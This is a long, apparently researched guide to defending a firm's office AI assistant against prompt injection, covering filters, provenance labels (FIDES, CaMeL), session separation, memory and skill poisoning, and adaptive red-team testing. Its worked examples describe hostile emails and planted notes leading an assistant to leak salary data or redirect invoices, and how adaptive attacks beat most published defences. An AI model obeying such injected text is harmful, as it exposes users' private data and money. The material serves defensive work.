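Scanning documents one at a time can also miss an attack split across several of them. One document might say that invoices follow the procedure in another file, and that file might list the stranger's address. Each looks ordinary on its own. Datta and colleagues tested attacks that broke an instruction into pieces, and almost none worked against SONAR, but all the pieces were in the same text.

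Web pages and the text that skills fetch can change after a scan, so the program should scan the exact copy it is about to give the model instead of relying on an earlier scan of the same address. For files on the shared drive, it can store a hash with each scan result and rescan a file when its hash no longer matches.

### Whether to use a filter that attackers can beat

Critics of filters point out that an attacker needs only one version of a text to get through. Several of these classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can privately test versions of an email until one passes. Datta and colleagues argue that detectors built on language models share the weaknesses of the models they protect, and report that one of them, DataSentinel, failed every time against an attack designed for it. Liu tested only fixed attacks and treats the catch rates as upper limits, citing work by Nasr and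 others in which adaptive attackers got past defences of this kind.

Filters are worth having because of the other attackers. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few templates, and a classifier can learn to recognise copies. A filter may also hinder a persistent sender. If it independently stopped nine in ten of the emails that would have worked, each one's chance of success would fall from 3% to 0.3%, and the chance of at least one success in fifty emails would fall from 78% to about 14%. The chance of at least one success would stay at 78% if the sender had already tested his emails on the same filter.

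Researchers who build and test these tools mostly don't claim more than this. Liu recommends combining a detector with controls on the system around the model, and Dhouib and colleagues warn that RAISED is no substitute for access control or for giving an agent fewer powers. A filter that costs little and rarely interrupts anyone is worth having for the copied attacks it stops, but it would be a mistake to count it as a cut in the attack graph and relax another control in return. If learning that an attacker could beat the filter would lead the firm to require approval before the assistant sends mail, the firm should require approval from the start.

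## Limiting what untrusted content can cause

Requiring approval before the assistant sends mail protects the firm even if the assistant has read a hostile email and started to follow its instructions. Several other controls restrict what the assistant can do after it reads anything a stranger could have written. These controls require the program around the model to track where text came from.

### Labels that follow the data

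A provenance label is attached to data and records where the data came from and how far that source is trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels with two parts. The integrity part records whether someone untrusted could have written the data, and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read it.

The program labels data whenever a tool returns it, without using the model. One result can carry several labels. For example, the body of an outside email is untrusted, but the date that the firm's mail server stamped on it is trusted. The firm can take most of its labels from the map, which already lists who can write to each source.

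When the program mixes data, the result is trusted only if every part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If these were instead lists of possible writers, the summary's list would include all four people, because any of them could have written something that ended up in it.

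Whatever the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. The label therefore also covers implicit spread. *Ghost in the Agent* proposes an auditor that traces this influence from recorded runs. This could help an investigation, but it happens too late to stop an action.

### A forwarding request, step by step

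Suppose the payroll manager asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. In one message, a stranger asks for the salary spreadsheet, and the assistant forwards it to him.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manager makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read it | Trusted, anyone may read it |
| The program adds the stranger's email | Untrusted, for the manager and the stranger | Untrusted, for the manager and the stranger |
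| The assistant opens the spreadsheet | Trusted, for the manager and the finance director | Untrusted, for the manager only |
| The model writes a call to send the spreadsheet to the stranger | Untrusted, for the manager only | Untrusted, for the manager only |

Before it sends anything, the program checks that the call comes from a trusted context and that every recipient is allowed to read what the email contains. The call fails both checks, so the program refuses it and does not send the spreadsheet.

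A firm can require both rules or accept either, depending on the sink. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let an email go out if it met either rule. If the manager herself asks the assistant to send the spreadsheet to an auditor, the context is trusted, so the program can assume she means to share it. If the context is untrusted but all the recipients are already allowed to read the contents, a hostile instruction can cause a nuisance but can't leak anything. For payments, they always required a trusted context.

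The program can also block the manager's own requests. If she next asks the assistant to send some minutes to a client, the program refuses again, because the stranger's email is still in the context and the client isn't on the list of readers. When Costa and colleagues added labels and rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of AgentDojo Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### CaMeL

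One way to keep the context trusted is to stop the model that chooses actions from reading any outside text. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a separate model with no tools reads that text instead.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds labels to this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
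2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the planner never reads.
3. When the plan needs a detail from a piece of text, such as a date from an email, the interpreter passes the text to the reader and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

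If the payroll manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan is to fetch the mail, have the reader summarise it and show her the result. The stranger's request can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards a spreadsheet.

Separation alone doesn't protect the details of a step that is already in the plan. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to message Bob at the address he gave in a group chat. A stranger who can post in the chat might get the reader to return his own address instead of Bob's. The plan doesn't change, but the message goes to the stranger. The check in step 5 can stop this, because the address came from an untrusted source.

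### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner decide what to do as it goes along:

1. The planner starts with a trusted context and calls tools in the usual loop.
2. If part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, the program stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read the rest.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
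4. It can also have a reader with no tools answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, and the program can restrict its form, for example to yes or no.
5. If the planner has to read a variable to continue, it can open it, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
6. The program checks the rules before every tool call.

For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if any of the latest emails requests a meeting. The planner has the reader answer yes or no, and opens only that answer. A stranger can influence the answer but can't put an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest that a policy could allow some actions after such an answer, but they didn't test this feature.

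### Results on AgentDojo

Without a defence, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o. None succeeded against FIDES when the program enforced the rules. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and found that none was real. When FIDES hid text in variables without enforcing any rules, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open a variable containing hostile text and continue.

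The table shows the share of users' tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | No defence, GPT-4o (%) | Labels without hiding, GPT-4o (%) | FIDES, GPT-4o (%) | No defence, o1 (%) | FIDES, o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 54.3 |

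FIDES cut the average completion rate across the four groups from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 61% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. GPT-4o often confused variable names, which today's models would probably do less. A better model wouldn't help with the many banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because the rules are supposed to stop that.

The security result also depends on labels that a firm couldn't copy, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A firm doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to label each field according to who can write to it. It will usually have to mark more fields as untrusted, so the assistant will complete fewer tasks. If the firm marks a field as trusted by mistake, an attack through that field will succeed.

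In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the checks off. They also cite a separate test on the Slack tasks, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its checks on.

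Both designs also use more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model fees of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer.

### Where labels get lost

Labels protect the firm only if the program tracks them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found a case in which CaMeL doesn't. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as confidential. The plan can then email the "yes" to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can't influence the plan would struggle to use this, but it shows how easily such software can go wrong.

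One approach is a small programming language with a machine-checked proof that labels follow data through any program written in it. The guarantee still depends on the operator labelling the sources correctly and keeping the checks at the sinks. An agent built in the language completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed more tasks largely because its plans can include an endorsement, an explicit step that treats an untrusted value as trusted. The planner decides on endorsements before it reads any outside text, so that text can't influence them, but a careless planner could still endorse too much.

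*CaMeLoT* addresses a different weakness of CaMeL, which checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a mathematical model and check every path through it before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The check can also enforce requirements on the whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. It sometimes rejects a safe plan because the model of a loop includes paths the loop could never take.

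Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to that address.

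The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second agent's planner reads only the instructions. In their own tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the single worked attack is better evidence of the weakness. They ran CaMeL without policy checks, but checks might not have helped once the label was gone. The office assistant should therefore treat every message from another firm's agent as untrusted data.

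In the published design of FIDES, ordinary code checks each tool call. The language model decides when to open a variable, but opening one makes the rules stricter. This doesn't match the objection in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies and that an attacker can therefore get past them by confusing the model.

### A false fact that a person believes

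Suppose a stranger emails a firm, claiming that one of its regular suppliers has moved its accounts department and giving a new address for invoices. An employee asks the assistant for a summary of the day's mail, and it accurately reports the claim. She believes the claim and tells the assistant to send the supplier's invoices to the new address.

The program has labelled the email and the summary as untrusted, and no tool call has broken a rule. But the employee believes the claim and types the address herself in a new request. The program treats what employees type as trusted, so the address no longer carries the untrusted label.

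Costa and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from what FIDES protects against. For example, one of AgentDojo's attacks only makes the assistant recommend a certain destination to a traveller, without changing the assistant's actions or leaking anything. They point out that the program still has the text marked as untrusted and can show this to the user. In the invoice example, the user could see in the summary that the new address comes from a sender the firm has never dealt with. Checking addresses against the firm's supplier records would also help, provided the program does the same for addresses that employees type.

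A similar problem arises when the user tells the agent to obey a document. Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can block all payments based on files, but they can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. An attack of this kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. Garby and colleagues note that four independently built systems were left with much the same few cases, and they take this to be a limit of the whole approach.

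### Separation, the Rule of Two and confirmation

A firm that can't build a full labelling system can use parts of the idea. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a plan made in advance would never include, such as a payment in a task that only summarises transactions. Separating the planner from the reader should stop most of these attacks without any labels.

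Keeping untrusted content away from the planner only works if the plan doesn't let that content choose the agent's actions. In one task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so the agent could carry out whatever the file said. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policy checks were off. Requests like "deal with my mail" can lead to the same kind of plan, because the right steps depend on what the mail contains.

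Meta's Rule of Two needs even less machinery. The firm could divide the office assistant's work into three kinds of session, each with only two of the three properties:

| Session | Reads untrusted content | Can reach private data | Can send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through mail | Yes | Yes | No, it only drafts replies |
| Looking things up on the web | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sending out documents | No | Yes | Yes |

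The division is easy to explain and check, but keeping the sessions apart takes care. The mail session can't open web pages, since a web request can carry data out. The sending session can't read shared documents that contain text pasted from outside. Memory is the biggest difficulty, because if the mail session saves a note and the sending session loads it, the sending session then has all three properties. The firm therefore has to count saving a note as changing something, or keep a separate memory for each kind of session.

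When a task needs all three properties, the firm can have a person confirm the risky step. Garby and colleagues cite the makers of another labelling system, who found that many ordinary tasks involve data flows "that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of answering many such questions, and that an attacker can talk them into agreeing.

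Labels can reduce the number of questions. Suppose each employee's assistant sends ten emails a day. Confirming them all would mean 2,000 questions a day across the firm. If the rules clear nine emails in ten automatically, each employee gets one question a day and is more likely to read it.

Ordinary code should build the question from the tool call itself, with the full address, the names of any attachments and the source of the address. For example, the employee might read: "Send salaries.xlsx to an outside address? The address comes from an email you received today." If the model writes the question instead, hostile text in the context can influence it, and wording such as "Send the report to the client?" may hide an unfamiliar address.

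### Controls on memory

The invoice attack succeeds because the saved note doesn't show that its content came from a stranger. According to Matsuoka, the most reliable controls include recording where stored data came from and limiting the agent's powers in ways that don't depend on the model.

To keep that record, the program should store each note with the combined label of the context in which the assistant wrote it. A summary of a conversation should get the combined label of the conversation. In May, the program would load the address as untrusted and either refuse to use it or ask the employee first.

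If the program loaded even one untrusted note as ordinary text, the whole context would become untrusted. An assistant that loads all its notes at the start of every session would soon be unable to send anything. The program can avoid this as FIDES does, by keeping the text of untrusted notes in variables until a task needs it. It can also ask the employee to confirm a note once, then relabel the note as trusted. It should ask carefully, because everything the assistant does later will rely on the answer.

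Write permissions reduce the number of such questions. The program can store preferences from the settings page as trusted. The assistant can add notes only to a separate store for untrusted entries and can't edit or replace trusted ones. A stranger's email then can't overwrite an address for invoices that is already in an employee's preferences.

An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm. If the program deletes unconfirmed notes after 30 days, a note saved on 10 March is gone by 9 April and can't affect the invoices in May. The attack may still work in the meantime. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of at least one success over five sessions was 84%. If only two of those sessions take place before the note expires, the chance is:

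0.9 × (1 − 0.58²) = 0.60, or about 60%

So expiry helps most against attacks triggered by a rare task, and does little against those triggered by something the employee does every day.

### Telling the model not to remember

An easier approach is to tell the model which text is untrusted and let it decide what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four such defences on six models: a simple instruction not to form memories from outside content, a longer instruction improved by an automated search, markers around the outside text with a strict reminder, and the simple instruction combined with markers. They attacked each defence with their original template and with one that the same search had adapted to that defence.

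The table shows how many of the false memories aimed at what the assistant says were saved when the model itself managed the memory.

| Model | No defence (%) | Improved instruction, original attack (%) | Improved instruction, adapted attack (%) | Instruction and markers, original attack (%) | Instruction and markers, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
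| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

No defence was best for every model. The improved instruction worked well on Kimi K2.6 until the researchers adapted the attack, and then 64.6% of the false memories got through. Markers combined with the simple instruction held up on Kimi but failed on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simple instruction alone stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with it GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories. A firm that changes its model therefore has to test the defence again.

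The adapted attack wasn't always the strongest available. It sometimes did worse than the original, as it did on DeepSeek with markers, so the low figures may be too optimistic. The instructions interfered little with normal use, since with either one in place, all the models still saved most of what users directly asked them to remember.

These defences also use provenance, since they mark for the model which text came from outside. But they depend on the model acting on those markers, whereas a program that blocks writes to the trusted store works the same way whichever model the firm uses.

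Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, tested what happens once bad content is already in place. In their system, HARD, a language model studies failed runs and repeatedly revises the rules for what the agent may read and do. With HARD, attacks succeeded in 6.7% of tests with poisoned memory and 10.2% with poisoned skills. Across these and two other kinds of attack, three defences written by people let through between 13% and 66% of attacks. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks with HARD, 86% instead of 56% when its memory was poisoned. But the adaptive attacks in the study came from the user's own messages, so the results don't show how well HARD would work against an attacker who adapts a planted memory to it.

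### Approving skills

A poisoned skill can affect all 200 employees, while a poisoned note usually affects only one. Skills also change less often than notes, so it is practical for someone at the firm to read each one before the assistant loads it. Testing a skill isn't enough, because it can do its advertised job perfectly and still contain an instruction that takes effect only when triggered.

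The reviewer should read the raw text and any code, and compare the tools the skill uses with the skill's purpose. For example, a skill for writing meeting minutes does not need to send email. The program can then store a hash of the approved version and refuse to load any other. This also stops the assistant from editing its own skills.

Approval covers only what the reviewer has read, so if a skill fetches a web page while it runs, the program should label that page as it would any other. The firm could also have the program block every tool a skill doesn't need, so that a reviewer's mistake does less harm.

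### Signed content and approved sources

If the program treats everything from outside as untrusted, the assistant can't act on a genuine email from the firm's bank, so the firm may decide to trust some outside sources. A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued the content and that nobody has altered it since. Mail servers can use the DMARC standard to make a similar check on senders' addresses. A list of approved sites is simpler and records only which addresses the firm has decided to accept.

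Such checks help with ordinary tasks. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent for a password reset link from their mailbox. An agent that can tell trusted senders from others could return only a link from a trusted one. Their version of FIDES couldn't tell them apart, so it failed this task.

These methods can identify who published something, but not whether the publisher is an attacker. A stranger can register a domain, set up DMARC and send an email that passes every check, because the checks confirm only that the email came from that domain. A valid signature from an unknown sender therefore shouldn't raise the content's trust label. A missing signature doesn't imply an attack either, since most unsigned pages are harmless.

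The methods also fail if someone takes over a trusted source. An attacker who gets into a supplier's mail account can send genuine mail from it, and the program will label his instructions as the supplier's. An approved domain can expire and change hands, as Salesforce's did. An attacker doesn't need to break in if the trusted site publishes other people's text. The firm might approve a code-sharing site because it trusts one project there, but strangers can comment on that project's pages. Even an honest supplier may forward a customer's email with a hidden instruction at the bottom.

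The firm can handle some of these cases by labelling text according to its author instead of the site. On the code-sharing site, the firm could trust the project's own documentation but not the public comments. This works only if the program can tell the two apart and the author hasn't copied in someone else's words.

The firm can also limit what each source is trusted for. A rule could let a supplier's signed email propose changes to that supplier's own delivery address, but never to another supplier's address or to the assistant's instructions. If an attacker takes over the supplier's account, he can misdirect that supplier's deliveries until somebody notices, but he can't use the account to get the salary spreadsheet.

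## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A rule about which addresses a supplier can change is easy to test, because a program either enforces it or doesn't. A defence that depends on how a model responds to text is harder to test, since the firm can't collect the texts that future attackers will write.

Many developers run a fixed set of known attacks against a defence, which shows how well it handles those attacks. An adaptive test gives a person or a program access to the defence and a budget, and lets them revise the attack after each failure. The firm needs both. A fixed set is easy to rerun after every update, so the firm can use it to check whether an old weakness has come back, but it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

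### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences. The makers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero. Two of the defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model, and the others dealt with prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They chose from several automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

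Most of the defences let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
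| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard, Protect AI and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because the test tasks and attacks differed.

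Meta-SecAlign also stopped every immediate attack in the tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, so it looked almost perfect in two separate fixed tests. RAISED's low score also came from fixed attacks, so that score may not stay low against attackers who adapt either.

On a selected group of defences and tasks, at least one human participant beat the defence every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A team therefore can't rely on automated attacks alone. The human result combines all the participants' attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

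All twelve defences try to stop a model from receiving or obeying hostile text. Unlike FIDES and approval rules, none of them limits what an agent can do afterwards. A tester running an adaptive test of FIDES or approval rules has to look for different weaknesses. Rewording an email shouldn't matter if ordinary code blocks the recipient, so the tester should look for a sink the firm left off the map, a source with the wrong label, or a confirmation question that misleads the employee.

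### How much help to give the attacker

Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on the computing power their attacks could use, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust. But the firm also has to decide whether a defence is worth buying, which depends partly on whether an attacker needs ten minutes or a month to break it.

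The firm can get both answers from one test by recording how the success rate changes as the attacker puts in more effort. An attack may take little effort. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the black-box method took about 0.6 hours to search for an attack on one task and about 2.4 hours for one that worked on many tasks.

Some of the attackers in these tests got help that may seem unrealistic. The automated attack on the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score, which a stranger who emails the firm would never see. But he could get the scores from his own copy of any classifier in the table except Model Armor. Against MELON, 76% of attacks succeeded without any knowledge of its design, so keeping the design secret gave little protection.

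For the office assistant, an adaptive test could go like this:

1. The firm builds a copy of the assistant with the real defences, invented data and mail that goes nowhere.
2. It chooses an attacker profile and gives the testers everything that attacker could find out, including how the defences work.
3. It sets a budget in attempts, hours and choice of attacking model.
4. The testers attack, see whatever results the profile allows, and revise.
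5. The firm records every attempt and counts a success only if the assistant carried out the harmful action.
6. If the firm changes a defence in response, the testers start again with a new budget.

The last step is easy to skip. If a team fixes the weaknesses the testers found and then reruns the same attacks, the test is no longer adaptive.

### Attacks on other tasks and models

A full adaptive test is expensive, so a firm might prefer to reuse attacks others developed. Whether this works depends on how well those attacks transfer to its own system.

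Hofer and colleagues developed general-purpose attacks on office, banking and Slack tasks, then tried them on travel tasks, which they had not used in development. Against Qwen3-4B, the black-box attacks worked almost as well on the travel tasks. Against GPT-5, they still worked on new combinations of office, banking and Slack tasks but never on travel tasks. An unoptimised attack that simply stated the attacker's goal in the planted text worked about 25% of the time on Slack tasks and almost never on office or travel tasks. A firm that tested its assistant only on office tasks could therefore badly underestimate the risk of connecting it to Slack.

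Attacks carried over less well between models. The white-box attacks from Qwen3-4B mostly failed on commercial models but did much better on larger models from the same family. On a set of tasks where the attacks had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, the general-purpose version succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on a 235-billion-parameter version. An attacker could therefore practise on the small model, which is cheap to run, before attacking a firm that uses a larger one.

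The researchers did not test whether their black-box attacks carry over between models, and attacks written in ordinary sentences might do so more easily. Some evidence about attacks written by people comes from a large public competition in indirect prompt injection run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). According to Hofer and colleagues, 95 attacks from the competition that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed commercial model.

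A borrowed attack may fail on the firm's assistant because its author designed it for a different model. The firm's testers should therefore develop attacks on the model the firm uses, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces that model.

### Results in system cards

A firm that rents a commercial model can read its system card, where the developer describes how it tested the model. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic include results on attacks from Gray Swan, which organised the competition. Staff from both developers, Meta and two government institutes helped write Dziemian and colleagues' paper, so Gray Swan's tests involve outsiders but aren't wholly independent of the companies whose models are tested.

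The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the test scenarios. OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Card | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5 |
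| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with 27.0% in one and 20.0% in the other, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings. The results therefore don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Comparisons within one card are safer. Astra clearly did better than Sol in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's.

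Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card, so the 2.0% is a rough guide to the newer model too. But injection tests don't cover users who ask for harm directly. The same card reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests.

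OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, months before it released Astra. People had adapted those attacks to earlier models, but not to the released version of Astra, so this was a fixed test for Astra. Allowing 15 attempts makes a test adaptive only if the attacker can learn from one attempt to the next.

OpenAI also ran its own test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. These rates are per query, so Astra's 0.21% failure rate can't be compared with the 8.5%, which allows 15 attempts. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training, so the result may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

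An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, it still reached 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

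According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A firm that builds its own assistant on a commercial model should check whether it gets those safeguards.

### What no successes in 300 trials means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is good news, but the attacks' true success rate could still be above zero.

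Suppose the firm tries 300 hostile emails on its assistant and none succeeds. If each had probability *p* of success, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true success rate were above about 1%, the firm would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so for the 129 browser scenarios it is about 2.3%.

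Now suppose the assistant meets 500 hostile emails over the next few years. If the true rate is at the bound, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993, or about 99%

The true rate may be far lower. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one successful attack over 500 emails would be only about 5%. The firm can't distinguish these two cases with 300 trials. To rule out a chance above 5%, it would need about 29,000 trials without a successful attack, which is one reason to put a limit on the sink instead of trying to prove that the model never fails.

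The trials also have to be independent. If the firm ran 15 emails 20 times each to get its 300 trials, it may have learned little more than it would have from 15 independent trials, for which the bound is about 18%. Hofer and colleagues found that successes do cluster. Against GPT-5, attacks written for a single task had almost the same average success rate as general-purpose ones, but they worked at least once on only about 14% of the task combinations, compared with 30% for the general-purpose attacks. A test report should give both the average success rate and the share of combinations on which an attack worked at least once.

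Even 29,000 trials would measure the firm's defence only against attacks like the ones it tried. Meta-SecAlign's 2% attack success rate was a sound measurement for fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Testing more fixed attacks would have made the 2% more precise without bringing it closer to 96%. OpenAI similarly cautions that a test in which Astra never attacked a planted target doesn't establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

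### A test for delayed attacks

The calculation above treats each email as one trial with an immediate result. A delayed attack needs a longer test. The firm could extend the design that Li and colleagues used into a full procedure for the office assistant:

1. Have the employee request the harmful action directly, in the copy with invented data. If the assistant can't do it even then, a failed attack shows nothing about the defence. Li and colleagues dropped such cases.
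2. Save a copy of the assistant's memory, skills and files.
3. Plant the hostile text where a stranger could put it, and give the assistant a normal task that makes it read the text. Record what it does and what it saves.
4. Run unrelated tasks. Use several different numbers, such as none, five and twenty, because the conversation history and skills don't fade at the same speed.
5. Restart the session, so that only persistent state remains. Do some runs without a restart to test the history as well.
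6. Send the harmless request that should trigger the attack.
7. Check every tool call, including the recipient, the amount and any attachments.
8. Compare the memory, skills and files with the saved copy.
9. Repeat everything without the hostile text, to see which changes the assistant makes anyway.

Steps 7 and 8 can give different answers:

| | Planted content gone | Planted content still stored |
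|---|---|---|
| No harmful action | The attack failed in this run | The attack may work on a later request |
| Harmful action | The attack worked and removed its own traces, or the program deleted them | The attack worked and may work again |

A team that checks only actions would mistakenly record the top right cell as a pass, even though a second trigger sometimes works after the first has failed.

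Fewer trials reach the later steps. Suppose the firm runs 300 full sequences and the assistant saves the hostile note in only 30 of them. If none of those 30 leads to a harmful action, the upper bound for the later steps is about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 trials would give. The firm can get a better estimate by placing notes directly in the test memory and starting at step 4, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in their tests of retrieval and use. It should still run some full sequences, because the wording the assistant saves may differ from the wording the testers would choose.

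### Signs of a poor test

Suppose a supplier tells the firm that its product stops 99% of injections. If every test case was a single request, the figure doesn't cover injected text that stays in the history or memory and takes effect later. The firm should ask how many turns the tests had, whether they included a restart, and whether anyone checked the stored state.

The figure also means little without a measure of lost usefulness. An assistant that refuses every task would stop 100% of attacks. A good report shows how many user tasks the assistant completed with and without the defence, both during attacks and in normal use. A weak model can also look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's task. Hofer and colleagues suspected this of Gemma3-4B, which resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the model stopped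 to ask a question and nobody in the test was there to answer, though in an office the employee might.

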